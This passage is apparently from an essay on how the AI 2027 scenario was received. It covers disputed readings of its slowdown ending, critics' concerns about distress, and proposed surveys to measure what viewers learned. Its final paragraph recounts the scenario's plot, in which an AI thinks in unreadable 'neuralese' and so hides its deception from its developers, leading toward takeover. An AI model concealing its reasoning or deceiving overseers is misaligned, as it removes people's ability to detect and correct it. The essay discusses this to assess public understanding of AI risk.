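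The authors deny recommending anything in AI 2027, and their later work supports them. In the slowdown ending, the president shuts down the projects of OpenBrain's American rivals and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. The plan they later recommended in AI 2040 instead has "multiple companies across multiple countries" developing AI slowly, according to Axios. Readers who took the slowdown ending as the authors' preferred policy were therefore mistaken. Max Harms, writing for MIRI, considered the race the only realistic path in the scenario and thought the slowdown depended on "wildly optimistic miracles", which would be another reason not to read it as a policy proposal.

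Still, readers can find a recommendation that nobody intended, and they have found quite different ones. Another critic thought the scenario read like a pitch to OpenAI's investors, because a company much like OpenAI beats every rival and is worth $8 trillion by October 2027. He didn't accuse Kokotajlo of doing this on purpose, but suspected that Kokotajlo had absorbed OpenAI's view of itself while working there. Since one reader found a case for government control and another found a pitch to investors, the buttons can't be determining the message by themselves, and what people brought to the story probably mattered a great deal.

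### Distress

A climate researcher raised a different concern with the authors, that frightening scenarios can harm people's mental health. The researcher suggested that a text written for wide publicity should first have to satisfy a panel of experts, including sceptics of fast AI progress, or at least be published with their comments. The researcher said that climate scientists who publish disaster scenarios generally go through much more review.

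Kokotajlo replied that he sympathised, but his first priority was to work out what the future might look like and communicate it clearly. He would protect people's mental health where he could without compromising that. He doubted that approval from sceptics would comfort anyone, since it would make the scenario harder to dismiss. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of short timelines, had already read a draft and liked it. Kokotajlo hoped the slowdown ending had helped, asked for other suggestions, and said the team might publish critics' responses alongside future work.

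He is right that a more credible warning can be more upsetting. But some distress comes from misunderstanding, which a writer can prevent without softening the forecast. Someone who believes the authors expect everyone to die in 2027 is more frightened than the authors' views would justify. By the time AI 2027 was published, all their median forecasts were later than 2027, and the deaths in the story come in 2030. Comments from sceptics might also help, by showing which parts experts dispute. Nobody appears to have measured how many readers AI 2027 distressed, how badly, or for how long.

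### How to find out what people learned

The video team could learn a lot by questioning ordinary viewers a month after they watched, including those who stopped early. Questions with right and wrong answers would be better than asking whether the video was informative, which would mostly measure whether viewers enjoyed it.

| Question | What it would test |
|---|---|
| By what year did the authors think superhuman AI was 50% likely? | Whether the viewer confused the story's date with the forecast |
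| Which events could turn out differently without changing the main conclusion? | Whether she can separate the argument from the decoration |
| Suppose OpenBrain had no close rival. What would the committee probably do, and why? | Whether she can apply the reasoning to a new case |
| What would make you think a takeover less likely? | Whether she has a belief that evidence could change |

These answers need a comparison group, because people who choose to watch the video may have known more to begin with. 80,000 Hours could create one by emailing its next video to a random half of its roughly 500,000 newsletter subscribers and surveying both halves a month later. Suppose the email leads 10% of the first half to watch, nobody in the second half watches, and watching raises concern by 0.3 SD. The average difference between the halves would then be only 0.03 SD, and detecting it would take about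 17,400 replies from each half, or 7% of the people in it. It would be easier to pay a few hundred strangers to watch either this video or an unrelated one, and the sample wouldn't be limited to people who already subscribe to a newsletter about the world's problems.

National opinion polls are too coarse to measure what people took from AI 2027. A video could teach millions of people something without changing how many name AI as the country's most important problem. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that only 4% of Americans would name it in 2027, even after AIs had become advanced hackers, and noted that climate change had recently scored 1% on the same question.

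Records of decisions show what officials and AI researchers took from AI 2027 better than surveys do. In the story, OpenBrain adopts "neuralese", a technique that lets an AI think in numbers people can't read, and so loses its best way of noticing that the AI is deceiving it. Scott Alexander, who wrote the prose for Kokotajlo and colleagues, hoped that when real researchers debate the same step, they will remember it as the decision that doomed humanity in AI 2027. If a company rejected neuralese, and its minutes showed that an engineer had brought up the scenario and colleagues had then checked whether its reasoning applied to their own system, that would be good evidence that a reader had learned something from it and used it.
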